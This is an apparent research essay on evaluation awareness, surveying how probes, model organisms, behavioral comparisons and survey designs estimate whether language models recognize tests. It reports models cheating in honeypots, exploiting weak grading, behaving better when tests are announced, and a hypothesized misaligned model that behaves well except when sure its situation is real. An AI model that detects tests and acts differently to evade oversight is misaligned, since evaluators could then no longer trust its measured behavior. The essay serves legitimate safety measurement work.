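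Devbunova seems too generous in taking the right-hand column as a sign that a probe can learn the real distinction once format stops giving it away. All the real requests came from ShareGPT and all the casual tests from MuTual, and the probe was scored on further prompts from the same sources, so it could reach these figures by learning what ShareGPT requests are about. The first line of an everyday dialogue also gives a model hardly any reason to suspect a test, so a probe that classifies every such line as a test is probably not detecting suspicion in the model. A better check would use tests and real requests from sources not used to train the probe.

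The 94.5% may also reflect what Llama believed about the prompts. Someone who receives a question with four lettered options will probably assume it comes from an exam, even if it was originally a customer's request. Llama may have assumed the same, in which case the probe misclassified the prompt but correctly detected Llama's belief. Format is a confound if the tester wants to know whether the model can distinguish real tests from real use. But if the tester wants to know whether the model believes it is being tested, format may be the main evidence the model uses.

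Asking models directly whether a prompt is a test has the same weakness. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked open models to classify Devbunova's prompts. Gemma 2 9B scored an AUROC of 0.676 on chat transcripts but 0.508 on these prompts, because it classified nearly everything in benchmark format as a test. The best model scored only 0.622.

Probes, tested mainly on two small Gemma models, still had an AUROC above 0.98 on rewritten prompts that pushed the models' own answers below chance, so the signal evidently survives a change of wording. But it may not be recognition. People distinguish tests from real chats with an AUROC of about 0.82, though on different prompts, so a near-perfect score from a probe on a model with 1 to 4 billion parameters suggests that the probe has found an easy cue.

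### A model that marks what it takes for a test

To determine what a probe measures, researchers need a model that shows what it recognized on each prompt without putting it into words. Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to mark tests with a section sign (§), using invented documents about models that do this. The trained model is a model organism, meaning a model with a known property that others can use to test detection methods. An earlier model organism, which writes Python type hints when it believes it is being tested, works only on coding tasks.

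The sign is useful as a label only if it changes with what the model believes about its situation. When the system prompt said that the conversation was not an evaluation, the sign appeared in less than 1% of answers on every prompt set in that comparison. The rate on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, rose from 5.0% to 94.3% when the prompt said that it was an evaluation. Saying that the model was in deployment had much less effect, perhaps because someone can also test a deployed model.

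Without such statements, the organism reacted mostly to prompts that look like exam questions. The sign appeared on nearly every MMLU question, 14.8% of WildChat conversations and almost none of the simulated agent tasks. Across prompts, the sign correlated with the original model's remarks that something looked like a test question (rank correlation 0.42), but not with its remarks that somebody was trying to evaluate it (−0.09).

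Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the sign from activations recorded before the model organism wrote it. They built every tool on the original Qwen model so that none could learn what the sign meant.

Four of the ten linear probes came from contrasting prompts, including one from the same 16 pairs that Heidari and colleagues used. The other six came from reasoning text that a judge had labeled for mentions of testing. The Jacobian Lens translates activations into the words they make the model more likely to produce later. The researchers used 22 ways of comparing the weight it gave to words about evaluation, deployment and unrelated subjects. An Activation Oracle is a copy of the model trained further to answer plain-language questions about activations inserted into it. The researchers asked the oracle whether the model believed it was in evaluation or deployment.

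The tools worked best on activations from just before the model began to reason. The table gives the AUROC at that point for WildChat, the reasoning benchmark BBH, and two sets of prompts designed to study evaluation awareness.

| Tool | WildChat | BBH | EvalAwareBench | Triggers | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe from the 16 pairs | 0.477 | 0.931 | 0.494 | 0.443 | 0.485 |
| Best probe | 0.794 | 0.850 | 0.512 | 0.527 | 0.661 |
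| Best Jacobian Lens readout | 0.821 | 0.777 | 0.657 | 0.516 | 0.717 |
| Best Activation Oracle readout | 0.562 | 0.716 | 0.702 | 0.517 | 0.632 |

None of these methods is reliable, and the medians make them look better than they are. Every BBH prompt in the study began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.973. Without BBH, the medians fall to 0.477, 0.527, 0.657 and 0.562, in the order of the table. For the three lower rows, the researchers also picked the best of many variants using these same results. To check how much the Activation Oracle's special training contributed, they compared it with an untrained copy, picking the best of 18 readouts for each. The copy reached a median of 0.580, compared with the oracle's 0.632.

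A probe from the same 16 pairs separated benchmark items from real chats with an AUROC above 0.7 in all six open-weight models, but it failed to identify which WildChat conversations this organism took for tests. This gap has more than one possible cause, because the models differ and Donnelly and colleagues chose the layer without looking at the sign. Still, one would expect such a gap if the direction separates kinds of text better than it detects recognition.

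Steering along that direction did change how often the sign appeared. On HarmBench, steering toward evaluation raised the rate from 5.0% to 40.8%, and steering toward deployment lowered it to 0.2%. So a direction can influence recognition and still be a poor measure of it. Prompts may naturally differ along that direction mostly because of other things, such as topic or style, and strong steering may overwhelm those differences.

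### How much the failure proves

In some ways the organism should have been an easy case. It relied on conspicuous cues, and it expressed its recognition in every marked answer, if only with a symbol. Donnelly and colleagues point out that a model whose recognition stays entirely internal would be harder to read. If a tool can't detect an exam question that the model is about to mark as one, testers have little reason to trust the tool on subtler cases.

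But the failure may be partly due to the label. On HarmBench, the original model's reasoning mentioned an intent to evaluate it in 14.0% of responses, while the organism seldom used the sign. A probe that correctly detected this kind of suspicion would score worse, because the sign stands for something narrower. The label could also make the WildChat scores too high. If the probe and the sign both respond to exam-like text, they will agree even if neither has anything to do with being tested.

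Building the tools on the original model also put them at a disadvantage, because the extra training may have changed how the organism represents a test. A developer would normally fit a probe to the model it wants to monitor. Repeating the experiment with other models and training methods would show whether the result is general, though making each organism takes substantial resources. For now, the experiment is good evidence that these particular tools don't work without adaptation, but weaker evidence that the activations contain no sign of recognition.

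### Internal readings in a safety audit

Developers are using internal readings in the meantime. Anthropic used them to measure unverbalized evaluation awareness in an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, and again for the judge's 1-to-10 scores in its audit of Mythos 5.2. In that audit, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or higher, which by Anthropic's definition means the model treats the situation as a test and "lets that awareness shape a substantive choice".

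That percentage is not the share of tests that Mythos 5.2 recognized. Scores between 2 and 5 cover both transcripts where the evidence is weak and transcripts in which the model plainly knew about the test but did not act on the knowledge. cheema complains that confusing wording and incomplete disclosure leave the actual prevalence unclear, and that the size and direction of the effect are missing. Publishing how many transcripts received each score would help if Anthropic also separated weak evidence from awareness that the model did not act on.

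Even then, readers would need to know how often the same procedure gives a 6 to transcripts of ordinary use. The experiment with the Qwen organism shows that a reading that looks like recognition may only reflect exam-like text. A judge who sees such a reading next to a careful choice may be quick to connect the two. To show that awareness shaped a choice, researchers would have to change the awareness and see whether the choice changed too.

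Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than the company believes. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey explains that Anthropic's interpretability team now puts more work into monitoring activations because models increasingly think without writing it down, and Mythos 5.2 solves problems without written reasoning much better than earlier Claude models did. One approach is to train Claude to translate its activations into readable text. Lindsey writes that it has become more urgent to improve and evaluate methods that inspect activations, as well as deploy them, which suggests that the team doesn't regard them as finished.

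Despite the poor results on the Qwen organism, such monitors can be worth deploying if they sometimes catch misconduct that other checks miss. To estimate how often a model recognizes tests, however, the rates of false positives and false negatives must be small or at least known.

### What a probe offers that a survey does not

A probe scores each transcript, whereas list experiments and randomized response designs can only estimate a rate over many rollouts. A tester could therefore read the highest-scoring transcripts, work out what revealed the test, and fix those prompts. A probe can also be applied before the model writes anything, while the other methods rely on a question at the end. Nor does a probe depend on the model's cooperation. A model that systematically denies recognizing tests can defeat a randomized response design, but a policy for answering questions wouldn't by itself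 change the model's activations during the earlier task.

Probing requires access to the model's internals. Anyone can probe an open-weight model, but outside testers of the leading commercial models usually have only the text interface and perhaps some token probabilities. Survey designs, by contrast, work through any interface that accepts a question.

The more fundamental requirement is trustworthy labels, and it affects rates as well as single cases. Suppose that a probe flags 66% of the rollouts in which the model recognized the test and 34% of the others, which is roughly what an AUROC of 0.72 allows. The raw share of flagged rollouts would be misleading, but the tester could correct it with the same formula that works for randomized response:

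*estimated rate = (share flagged − 0.34) / (0.66 − 0.34)*

If a probe as accurate as the best readout on the Qwen organism flagged 45.2% of 800 rollouts, the estimated rate would be 35%, with a margin of error of about 11 points. That is slightly less precise than a list experiment with the same number of rollouts (9.7 points) and much less precise than a direct question (3.3 points).

The correction also assumes that both error rates hold for the prompts being tested. In randomized response, the tester knows the odds of the die, but a probe's error rates have to be estimated from labeled cases. They can also change with the material, as the fall from 0.821 on WildChat to 0.516 on Triggers suggests. If the new test resembled an exam, and the probe therefore flagged 44% of the rollouts in which the model did not recognize the test, the correction would give a recognition rate of 31% for a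 model that recognized none of the tests.

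## Inferring recognition from differences in behavior

Testers can also infer recognition from a model's behavior, without questioning it or reading its activations. They run the same task under two conditions, one of which looks more like a test, and compare how often the model cheats, refuses or does whatever else the test measures. This requires only a text interface and gives direct evidence about whether the model would act differently in ordinary use.

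A difference in behavior depends both on how often the model recognizes the test and on how much recognition changes what it does. The comparison measures only the combined effect, so separating the two requires other information.

### Making a task look more or less like a test

In the most direct design, a program picks a random half of the prompts and adds a sentence saying that the task is an evaluation. *WARP*, by Li, Chew and colleagues, did this with browser agents, which are models that operate a web browser for a user. It studied attacks that hide instructions for the agent to obey in the material it reads. On DoomArena, one of four published benchmarks in the study, a sentence about evaluation lowered the attacks' success rate by 10.9 percentage points. A sentence of the same length about something else did not, which is an important control because any extra text might change an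 agent's behavior a little.

A tester can also remove whatever gives the test away. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that, in scenarios that tempt a model into misconduct, awareness depended more on whether the task was plausible than on whether the scenario was realistic. Removing instructions that told the model to reflect on its own thinking eliminated awareness even in capable models. This method doesn't require showing the model the word "evaluation", but the edits may change its behavior for reasons unrelated to awareness. For example, a model may be less careful without instructions to reflect.

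The WARP benchmark has the same problem. Its tasks were rewritten to be more realistic, which lowered evaluation awareness, and attacks then succeeded 80.7% of the time, compared with 22.3% on DoomArena. But the rewriting was also meant to make the tasks more challenging, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from awareness.

The third design compares a model's behavior in tests with its behavior in real use. Usually only the developer can do this, because it holds the logs. A developer can also build tests from the logs. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* does this, starting from de-identified conversations from a recent deployment. Real users wrote those prompts, so they should contain fewer signs of a test.

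### Two unknowns in one number

Let *a* again be the share of rollouts in which the model recognizes the test. Let *x* be the rate of some behavior, such as cheating, in those rollouts, and *y* the rate in the others. The overall rate is then

*a × x + (1 − a) × y*

If *a₁* is the recognition rate in the more test-like condition and *a₀* the rate in the less test-like one, subtracting one overall rate from the other gives

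*gap = (a₁ − a₀) × (x − y)*

The first factor is the difference in recognition, and the second is the effect of recognition on behavior, which cheema suggests calling evaluation sensitivity. A 20-point gap in behavior could mean that recognition rose by 25 points and changed the behavior in 80% of those rollouts, or that it rose by 80 points and changed the behavior in 25% of them.

A gap of zero is even less informative. The model may have recognized the test in neither condition, recognized it every time in both, or recognized it and acted the same anyway. Google DeepMind's *AutoHoney* comes close to an example of the last case. It gave models goals that conflicted with their task and planted opportunities for misconduct in real codebases. Awareness of the test usually suppressed the misconduct, but some models misbehaved even though they had recognized the test.

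If the tester knows *a₀* from another source, the formula can instead correct the test result. When asked, the six models in the WARP study classified more than half of the runs on every benchmark as evaluations. Suppose they had recognized half of the DoomArena runs, and the added sentence raised this to all of them. The drop of 10.9 points would then come from only half of the runs, so the full effect of recognition would be about 22 points. An agent that recognized no tests would fall for attacks about 11 points more often than the benchmark result indicates. The least reliable assumption is the figure of one half, since a model that calls a run a test when asked may not have thought so while working.

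### One added line and Claude Fable 5.2

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports results from a honeypot, a task that offers a tempting opportunity to cheat. In some rollouts, the prompt began with the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of rollouts without the line and 7% with it. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%.

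To get a recognition rate from these figures, one has to assume that the line made Fable 5.2 recognize the test every time and had no other effect. Then *x* is 7%, and the share of rollouts in which the model had recognized the test without the line is

*a = (y − 34) / (y − 7)*

with *y* in percent. Everything depends on *y*, the rate at which Fable 5.2 would take the shortcut if it did not suspect a test.

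| Shortcuts by an unaware model (*y*) | Recognition without the line (*a*) |
|---|---|
| 34% | 0% |
| 40% | 18% |
| 50% | 37% |
| 70% | 57% |
| 100% | 71% |

All five rows fit the data equally well. The last row sets a limit because *y* cannot exceed 100%, but a range of 0% to 71% is too wide to be a useful estimate. For Fable 5.1, whose behavior barely changed, the same calculation gives a range of 0% to 91%.

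Taking *y* from a related model assumes that the two models are equally honest. If Fable 5.2 would cheat as often as Fable 5.1 did without the line (57%), its recognition rate would be 46%. But Fable 5.2 may be more honest. It cheated about 10% of the time across all of peralice's honeypots, and the next lowest rate was about 30%, for Opus 5.5. That low rate isn't conclusive, because a model that recognizes honeypots and avoids cheating in them would also have one.

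Another result points toward recognition. peralice gave Fable 5.2 a programming task from an ordinary benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, that had exploitable flaws but was not built as bait. Fable 5.2 exploited them, for example by tuning its program to the cases used for scoring. peralice thinks Fable 5.2 exploits weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5 does and is more restrained only where the opportunity to cheat is distinctive. This reading is plausible but rests on a single task. The experiment with the added line also used only one honeypot, and peralice chose that line because it seemed the most telling of several changes tried in earlier work. peralice calls the results very tentative and dropped the post's first title, which had described the model as paranoid.

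### When the line works as an instruction

The line given to Fable 5.2 described the task as part of a benchmark that measured behavior. A model could take the mention of measuring behavior as a request to behave well.

Plain instructions can have an effect of this size. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models cybersecurity challenges with and without orders not to cheat. The orders reduced the share of runs with cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, close to the drop for Fable 5.2. In four models, however, they sometimes made cheating more common. The strictest version also threatened automatic failure, which hints at grading, so the effects of the order and the hint are hard to separate.

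If the added line works partly as an instruction, the calculation for Fable 5.2 changes. Suppose a model that recognized the test on its own would take the shortcut 20% of the time, and the line reduced this to 7%. With *y* at 50%, the recognition rate would be 53% instead of 37%. The upper limit of 71% would also no longer hold, because Fable 5.2 could have recognized the honeypot in every rollout, cheated in 34% of them anyway, and become more careful only when it read that someone was measuring its behavior.

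A better experiment would split the rollouts among several versions of the prompt, each with a different added line. One line would call the task a benchmark without mentioning behavior. Another would mention scrutiny but not a test, such as "Our security team reviews what agents do in this environment." A third would be neutral and equally long, as in the WARP study. If the security team line reduced shortcuts as much as the benchmark line, the model would probably be responding to scrutiny, which also exists in real use.

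### Worse in tests than in production

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, report an OpenAI study of its own agents on long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and must decide how to respond. The study compared success rates in safety tests with those in production (real use) on decisions that depended on a comparable distinction. All six models did worse in the tests, whereas the usual fear is that models behave better in them.

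Such a difference may have nothing to do with recognition. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* describes tests that mislead even though the model takes them for real, because the task differs from the one the model will do once deployed. For instance, a model might be tested on designing a company's security systems and then deployed in a different security role. The gap in behavior between a test and production can therefore include the effect of differences between the tasks. Matching the decisions, as Hsu and Arnesen did, should reduce that effect but can't guarantee its removal.

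Hsu and Arnesen therefore also ran an experiment in which they changed what the agent read about the test. Telling the agent that it was being evaluated did not significantly change its success rate. Telling it the purpose of the evaluation changed the rate substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects. The models with the largest gaps between tests and production also most often stated a wrong idea of the test's purpose. Hsu and Arnesen suggest that the gap may come from what a model thinks the test is measuring. The association is weak evidence by itself because it covers only six models, but the experiment also supports this explanation.

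An agent that reads that a test measures respect for restrictions also learns what the right decision is, which is a simpler explanation for part of the experimental result. The same information, phrased as an ordinary user instruction, might raise success just as much. Rollouts with that instruction and no mention of a test would show how much of the effect depends on recognition.

### Recognizing a test and misjudging its purpose

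If Hsu and Arnesen are right, the formula above is too simple, because there is no single *x*. A model that recognizes a test and guesses its purpose correctly may act differently from one that recognizes it and guesses wrong. Suppose an agent succeeds 70% of the time when it suspects nothing, 85% when it guesses the purpose correctly and 55% when it guesses wrong. If it recognizes every test and guesses correctly half the time, its overall success rate is still 70%, so a tester would see no gap even though recognition changed the agent's chances of success in every rollout.

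This may be why telling OpenAI's agents about the evaluation had no significant effect. They may also have recognized the tests already.

*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* provides more direct evidence that the purpose a model attributes to a test matters. It sorted the remarks about testing that Qwen3-32B made in its reasoning on FORTRESS, a set of requests for dangerous help. In some rollouts the model thought the user was testing its ability to follow instructions, and in others its boundaries. It complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it thought the test was about ability. The researchers then took rollouts that had not mentioned a test and restarted them with such a remark at the beginning of the reasoning. Of the 11 remarks they tried, 10 shifted compliance in the expected direction. A total rate of awareness for this model would therefore combine rollouts in which awareness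 predicts opposite behavior.

There may be no clear answer to whether a model believes it is being tested. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI researchers Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied a version of the o3 model from before its safety training. Its reasoning used words like "evaluation" and "training" somewhat interchangeably, or switched between them. The researchers often had difficulty telling whether the model thought it was in a safety test. They prefer the broader category of reasoning about rewards or oversight that lie outside the story of the task, which a model can do without having settled what kind of situation it is in.

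In one scenario, the prompt stated that the task was an evaluation, so recognition could hardly vary. One version gave the model a reason to underperform, because a high score would block its deployment. In the other version, a low score would block deployment. During training, several measures of "eval awareness" in the reasoning rose significantly, but only in the version with a reason to underperform. How much a model writes about a test can therefore depend on its incentives, even when the prompt states that the task is a test.

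Comparing told and untold rollouts would miss another kind of model. *deployment awareness matters more than evaluation awareness* describes a misaligned model that behaves well by default and deviates only when it is confident that the situation is real and its actions matter. Such a model does not need to recognize tests, and it would behave equally well with and without a line announcing an evaluation, so the comparison would show no difference. A line announcing real use might not expose it either, since a cautious model has little reason to believe the claim. For example, the Qwen model that marks tests with a section sign responded much less to a claim of deployment than to a claim of evaluation.

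### Models trained to write differently in a test

Researchers can avoid some of these unknowns by training a model to react to tests in a known way. Hua and colleagues did this with Python type hints, which are notes in a program that state what kind of data a variable holds. They trained a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model on invented documents in which evaluators like code with type hints and ordinary users prefer simpler code. Type hints are harmless, so the model's safety training shouldn't interfere with their use.

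In a small study at UK AISI, a researcher gave this model organism coding problems with prompts that stated whether it was being evaluated or deployed. With reasoning on, the model organism used type hints in about 70% of the evaluation cases and 12% of the deployment cases. The original model used them in 11% or 12% of cases in both conditions. Nearly all of the extra type hints came with reasoning that mentioned the test, so reading the reasoning would have caught them.

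The researcher then tried two ways of removing the mentions. When the prompt told the organism to answer immediately, it almost never mentioned the test but still used type hints in about 25% of tests, compared with 11% in deployment. The second way was resampling, in which a response that mentioned the test was replaced with a new one, up to 20 times, until the mention was gone. About half of those new responses still contained type hints. The researcher suggests that the prompt can influence the code through an explicit mention, through reasoning that leaves the test out (for example, about professional coding standards), or without any written reasoning. The table gives rough estimates of how often each route led to type hints in the test condition.

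| Condition | Explicit mention | Other reasoning | No written reasoning | Would occur anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 60% | – | – | 10% |
| Mentions resampled away | – | 15% | 15% | 10% |
| Reasoning off | – | – | 15% | 10% |

The 15% attributed to other reasoning depends on the assumption that the route without written reasoning contributes equally whether or not the model reasons.

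The organism should let a tester convert a behavioral gap into a recognition rate. If it writes type hints 70% of the time when it knows it is being tested and 12% when it believes it is deployed, then a rate of 35% on a new coding test would imply that it recognized about 40% of the rollouts as tests. But the UK AISI figures show that this conversion is fragile. Every test prompt included a statement that revealed the test, yet the gap between tests and deployment fell from about 58 points to 14 when the organism stopped reasoning. It presumably read the statement just as well, so recognition probably affected its code less. Most other wordings of the prompts also produced much smaller effects, although they differed little in meaning. A tester would therefore have to measure both reference rates, *x* and *y*, again for every setting.

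Kroiz, Kocher and Hua, in *Can Models be Evaluation Aware Without Explicit Verbalization?*, used a related model organism and also found that it wrote more type hints in response to test-like prompts with reasoning off. The model sometimes reasoned despite instructions not to, so they had to discard 17% of the responses in one experiment and 60% in another. The remaining responses may not be typical, since nearly all the discarded responses in the first experiment came from prompts that encouraged the model to consider its situation. Kroiz and colleagues recommend preventing reasoning by blocking the marker that opens it.

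Montoya, Haskins and Adams (2026), in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, resampled only the parts of the reasoning that mentioned the test, until their detector found no mentions. Type hint use still differed between matched test and deployment prompts, by 7.0 points in a Nemotron model organism and 65.3 points in a smaller Qwen3.5 one. A tester who relied on the written reasoning would have missed this difference in both.

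The two figures don't mean that the Qwen organism recognized tests nine times as often, because the training may have linked testing with type hints more firmly in one model than in the other. Probes that Montoya and colleagues trained on material without code still distinguished tests from deployment in both organisms after the mentions had gone. If anything, they did so better in Nemotron, which had the much smaller behavioral gap, with an AUROC of 0.81 compared with 0.71 in Qwen.

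### Adding and deleting the thought

Type-hint organisms react to tests because researchers trained them to. A 2026 experiment tested eight ordinary open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-32B, for reactions that nobody had trained on purpose. The models answered 500 items on each of four subjects: requests for harmful help, scenarios where misconduct would benefit the model, moral dilemmas and political opinions.

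The researchers inserted a sentence about being tested into reasoning that had none, then let the model continue. For comparison, they inserted sentences in which the model reflected on its own thinking without mentioning a test. To remove mentions of a test, they cut the reasoning off before the first one and resampled until the model finished without one. They also compared rollouts that spontaneously mentioned a test with others from the same prompt that didn't.

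Most of the effects were small. Inserting a sentence a third of the way through the reasoning had an effect of at most 0.06 on Cohen's omega, and removing mentions had at most 0.12, where 0.1 conventionally counts as small and 0.3 as medium. In the unprompted comparison, answers shifted by at most 3.7 percentage points. A sentence at the very start of the reasoning had a larger effect. On political questions, it made noncommittal answers 11.3 points more common, while the same kind of sentence a third of the way through had practically no effect. The researchers infer that models settle on an answer early and mention the test afterward.

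Other experiments have found larger effects. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo tested a model for scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals) and edited its reasoning during the tests. The Decoder reports that covert misconduct became more common when they deleted remarks about being tested and less common when they added such remarks. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo cites these experiments in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* as evidence that models act on their awareness of being tested. The UK AISI study also mentions that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more likely to behave badly when researchers suppressed the parts of its activations related to evaluation awareness.

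These results conflict less than they seem. Averages over eight models can hide a strong reaction in one of them. Qwen3-32B accounted for most of the effect on harmful requests, and *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* also found large effects in that model. On political questions, the inserted sentence moved gpt-oss-120b 26 points toward left-leaning answers and other models toward noncommittal ones, and these shifts partly canceled in the average. The choice of tasks also matters. The eight models seldom gave harmful or misaligned answers to begin with, so awareness could improve their behavior only slightly, whereas the scheming tests produced enough misconduct for a reduction to show.

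The small effects are also only those of removing sentences that mention a test, and a model may still recognize the test without writing them. When the researchers cut the reasoning off before the first such mention, most of the models needed several attempts to finish without mentioning the test again, and often reached the limit of 20. The prompt still contained whatever had given the test away. If the models recognized the test either way, deleting the sentence would have left *a* unchanged, and the formula would give no gap however strongly recognition influenced the answer.

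## Testing several methods on the same prompts

No published study appears to have compared an indirect survey design with the other methods on the same model and prompts. The study proposed here would do so, and would also show whether a technique that makes people more candid also makes a model more candid.

*Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (Weeber, Hinz and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that gives reason for doubt. Eleven language models and about 2,000 people answered the same factorial surveys, in which respondents rate short descriptions of a person or situation while researchers vary several details at once. Researchers can infer what respondents think of Muslims, for example, from how the ratings change with the described person's religion, without asking directly. Earlier research had found that people give fewer socially desirable answers in these surveys, partly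 because the purpose of the study is less obvious.

The German respondents were less willing to have Muslims, or people from mostly Muslim countries, close to them. Some models instead rated Syrians significantly better than Poles or Ukrainians, although less explicit tasks still showed negative biases. Weeber and colleagues suspect that naming the group triggers the socially desirable answers that models learn in training. This explanation isn't certain, because the other tasks differed from the surveys in many ways. But a list that includes "This conversation is a test" is just as explicit about its sensitive subject.

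### The study, step by step

1. Choose the quantity. Here it is *a*, the share of rollouts in which the model recognizes the test before anyone asks. Write down in advance which results would count for or against each method.
2. Assemble a few hundred tests and a similar number of real conversations. Make a copy of each test with an added line saying that it is a test.
3. Let the model finish its work on each prompt. Then have a program pick one question at random and send it as a new message. The options are a plain direct question, a coded direct question, the long list, the short list and a crosswise question.
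4. Run the checks with known answers, using the same settings.
5. Compare the estimates for each kind of prompt, before and after correcting for known errors.
6. Report the results for every question and every check, including the ones that failed.

The tester asks only one question per transcript, so no question can influence the answer to another. A probe can score every rollout before the tester asks the question, and a judge can search the reasoning in every rollout for mentions of a test. The copies with the added line also let the tester check whether the model acts differently when the prompt announces a test. Testing every method on the same prompts, as Manek did with probes and direct questions, keeps the tester from mistaking differences between prompts for differences between methods.

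The tests and the real conversations should contain similar shares of each kind of task. In Li and colleagues' collection, agents working with tools produced 24% of the test transcripts but 44% of the real ones, so a method that only detected tools would seem somewhat able to recognize real use. The model under study should also write all its own replies. Li and colleagues replaced up to nine of the last messages in real conversations with new ones from that model, but the identity of the original model still explained 8% to 11% of the variation in scores. Starting from the user's first message is safer, though it may be impossible to replay a long coding session that way.

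The list needs more rollouts than the direct question. Suppose the direct question gets 800 rollouts and the counts on the lists vary as much as in the earlier example. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 percentage points, the two lists together would need about 2,000 rollouts, or more if the difference varies between prompts.

Researchers should also report how often the model gave no usable answer to each question. If it refused the direct question in 20% of rollouts and the list in 2%, the two estimates would come from different sets of rollouts.

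### Checks with a known answer

A placebo item should give an estimate of zero. To check this, the tester compares the list that includes the placebo with a third list that has only the control items. "This conversation is in Latin" takes no judgment to reject, so a harder placebo such as "This conversation is a radio interview" would be a better check. The sample also has to be large enough to detect a false positive rate of 5%, which would not be unusual in surveys of people. The margin of error is about 4 percentage points with 2,000 rollouts per list, and almost 10 with 400.

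When the prompt announces a test, the list estimate should be close to 100%. Peter Aronow and three colleagues devised a similar check for surveys in *Combining List Experiment and Direct Question Estimates of Sensitive Behavior Prevalence*. People who admit to a trait when asked directly have no reason to leave it out of their count, so adding it to the list should raise their average count by 1.

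The researchers tried this on 1,014 online workers, using five lists on subjects that ranged from energy sources to Muslim teachers. Half the workers answered the direct questions first. Among those in this half who said yes, the item about the news channel CNN raised the count by 0.70 and the one about public transportation raised it by 0.79, both significantly below 1. Few people would hide an interest in CNN or public transportation, so concealment is an unlikely explanation. When the lists came first, none of the five results differed significantly from 1, though all were below it, at 0.70 to 0.91.

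Workers who had just seen CNN on a list were also 13 points more likely to say yes when asked about it directly, and the effect appeared again in a replication. Aronow and colleagues recommend randomizing the order of the questions. With a model, the tester can avoid the problem by copying the finished transcript and asking the direct question in one copy and the list question in another. This check assumes that the model would give the same direct answer in both copies, which the tester can verify by asking several times.

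Aronow and colleagues also combine the two questions into a single estimate:

*estimate = d + (1 − d) × (list difference among those who said no)*

Here *d* is the share who say yes to the direct question. When the direct questions came first, this reduced the variance of the list estimates by between 14% and 67%. But the formula assumes that nobody says yes falsely. Many models say that most real conversations are tests, and the formula would count all those answers as recognition, so it isn't safe to use on models without a correction.

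Lists with different wording, order or control items should give similar estimates. An older design, the double list experiment, can check this. The tester writes two sets of control items, A and B. Half the rollouts get set A with the sensitive item and set B without it, and the other half get the reverse. The model should see the two lists in separate copies of the transcript. This gives two estimates of the same rate, and averaging them reduces noise. If the estimates differ by more than chance allows, at least one set of control items is probably interacting with the sensitive item.

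Another check applies to methods that rely on privacy to make respondents more honest. Interviewers for Afrobarometer, a survey conducted across Africa, end by asking respondents who they think sent them. Blair and colleagues show that the share who name the government varies greatly between countries. A tester could likewise ask separate copies of the model who they think will read their answers. If they name the model's developer even after a promise of privacy, the model probably didn't believe the promise.

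### Correcting for a detector's errors

The checks also help the tester estimate how often a method goes wrong. Its sensitivity is the share of true cases that it detects, and its false positive rate is the share of other cases that it flags by mistake. If the tester knows both, the formula used earlier for randomized response and probes gives the true rate:

*true rate = (observed rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)*

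*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives this formula under its usual name, the Rogan–Gladen estimator. If a method flags 40% of rollouts, with a false positive rate of 15% and a sensitivity of 80%, the corrected rate is (0.40 − 0.15) / (0.80 − 0.15), or about 38%. The correction is small because the missed cases and the false positives nearly cancel. If the same method had flagged 20% of rollouts, the corrected rate would be about 8%.

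The formula is less reliable when the method is weak. An error of 3 points in the observed rate becomes an error of about 5 points in the corrected rate when the divisor is 0.65, as in the example, and 15 points when it is 0.2.

Error rates from one model may also be wrong for another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied models that grade other models' exam answers. On biology questions, the divisor for one grader was 0.38 when it graded Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.09 when it graded Gemma 3 12B. Using one model's error rates to correct the results for both made the weaker model look better, with apparently high confidence. A tester comparing two models' awareness should therefore measure the error rates separately for each.

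Sensitivity is the hardest of these numbers to obtain. It can be measured with prompts that announce a test, but this may overestimate a method's sensitivity on unannounced tests. The announcement leaves the model little room for doubt and removes most of its reason to hide what it knows. In an unannounced test, the model may have only a vague suspicion that it doesn't report. If the sensitivity in the example were 50% on unannounced tests, the true rate would be 71% instead of 38%. At 40% sensitivity, it would be 100%.

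Sensitivity can vary greatly with the kind of task, even when the prompt announces an evaluation. With such an announcement, the section-sign model that Donnelly and colleagues trained marked 94.3% of its answers on HarmBench, but only 51.4% on IFEval, which tests instruction following, and 6.3% on AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for agents. A single sensitivity estimate for all prompts would have been badly wrong for most of them. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) makes the same point about content moderation, where a correction goes wrong if the difficult cases are unlike those used to measure the errors.

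A placebo item or a prompt that says the conversation is not an evaluation would be a better source for a method's false positive rate than real conversations. If a model wrongly believes that a real user is testing it and says so, a method that detects this belief has not produced a false positive.

Because sensitivity is so uncertain, the tester should report the corrected rate for a range of plausible sensitivities. This matters most when the observed rate is close to zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a model that checked the work of customer-service agents and caught only about a fifth of the kinds of error they made. In one set of conversations it reported no errors, so the company could not tell how many there were. Similarly, if a model's reasoning rarely mentions being evaluated, the tester cannot tell from that alone how often the model knew it was.

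### Models that already hide what they know

A tester can measure sensitivity more directly on a model that is known to hide something. Openly available Chinese models are convenient for this because their developers trained them to avoid or deny facts about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models sometimes state these facts anyway, so they must know them.

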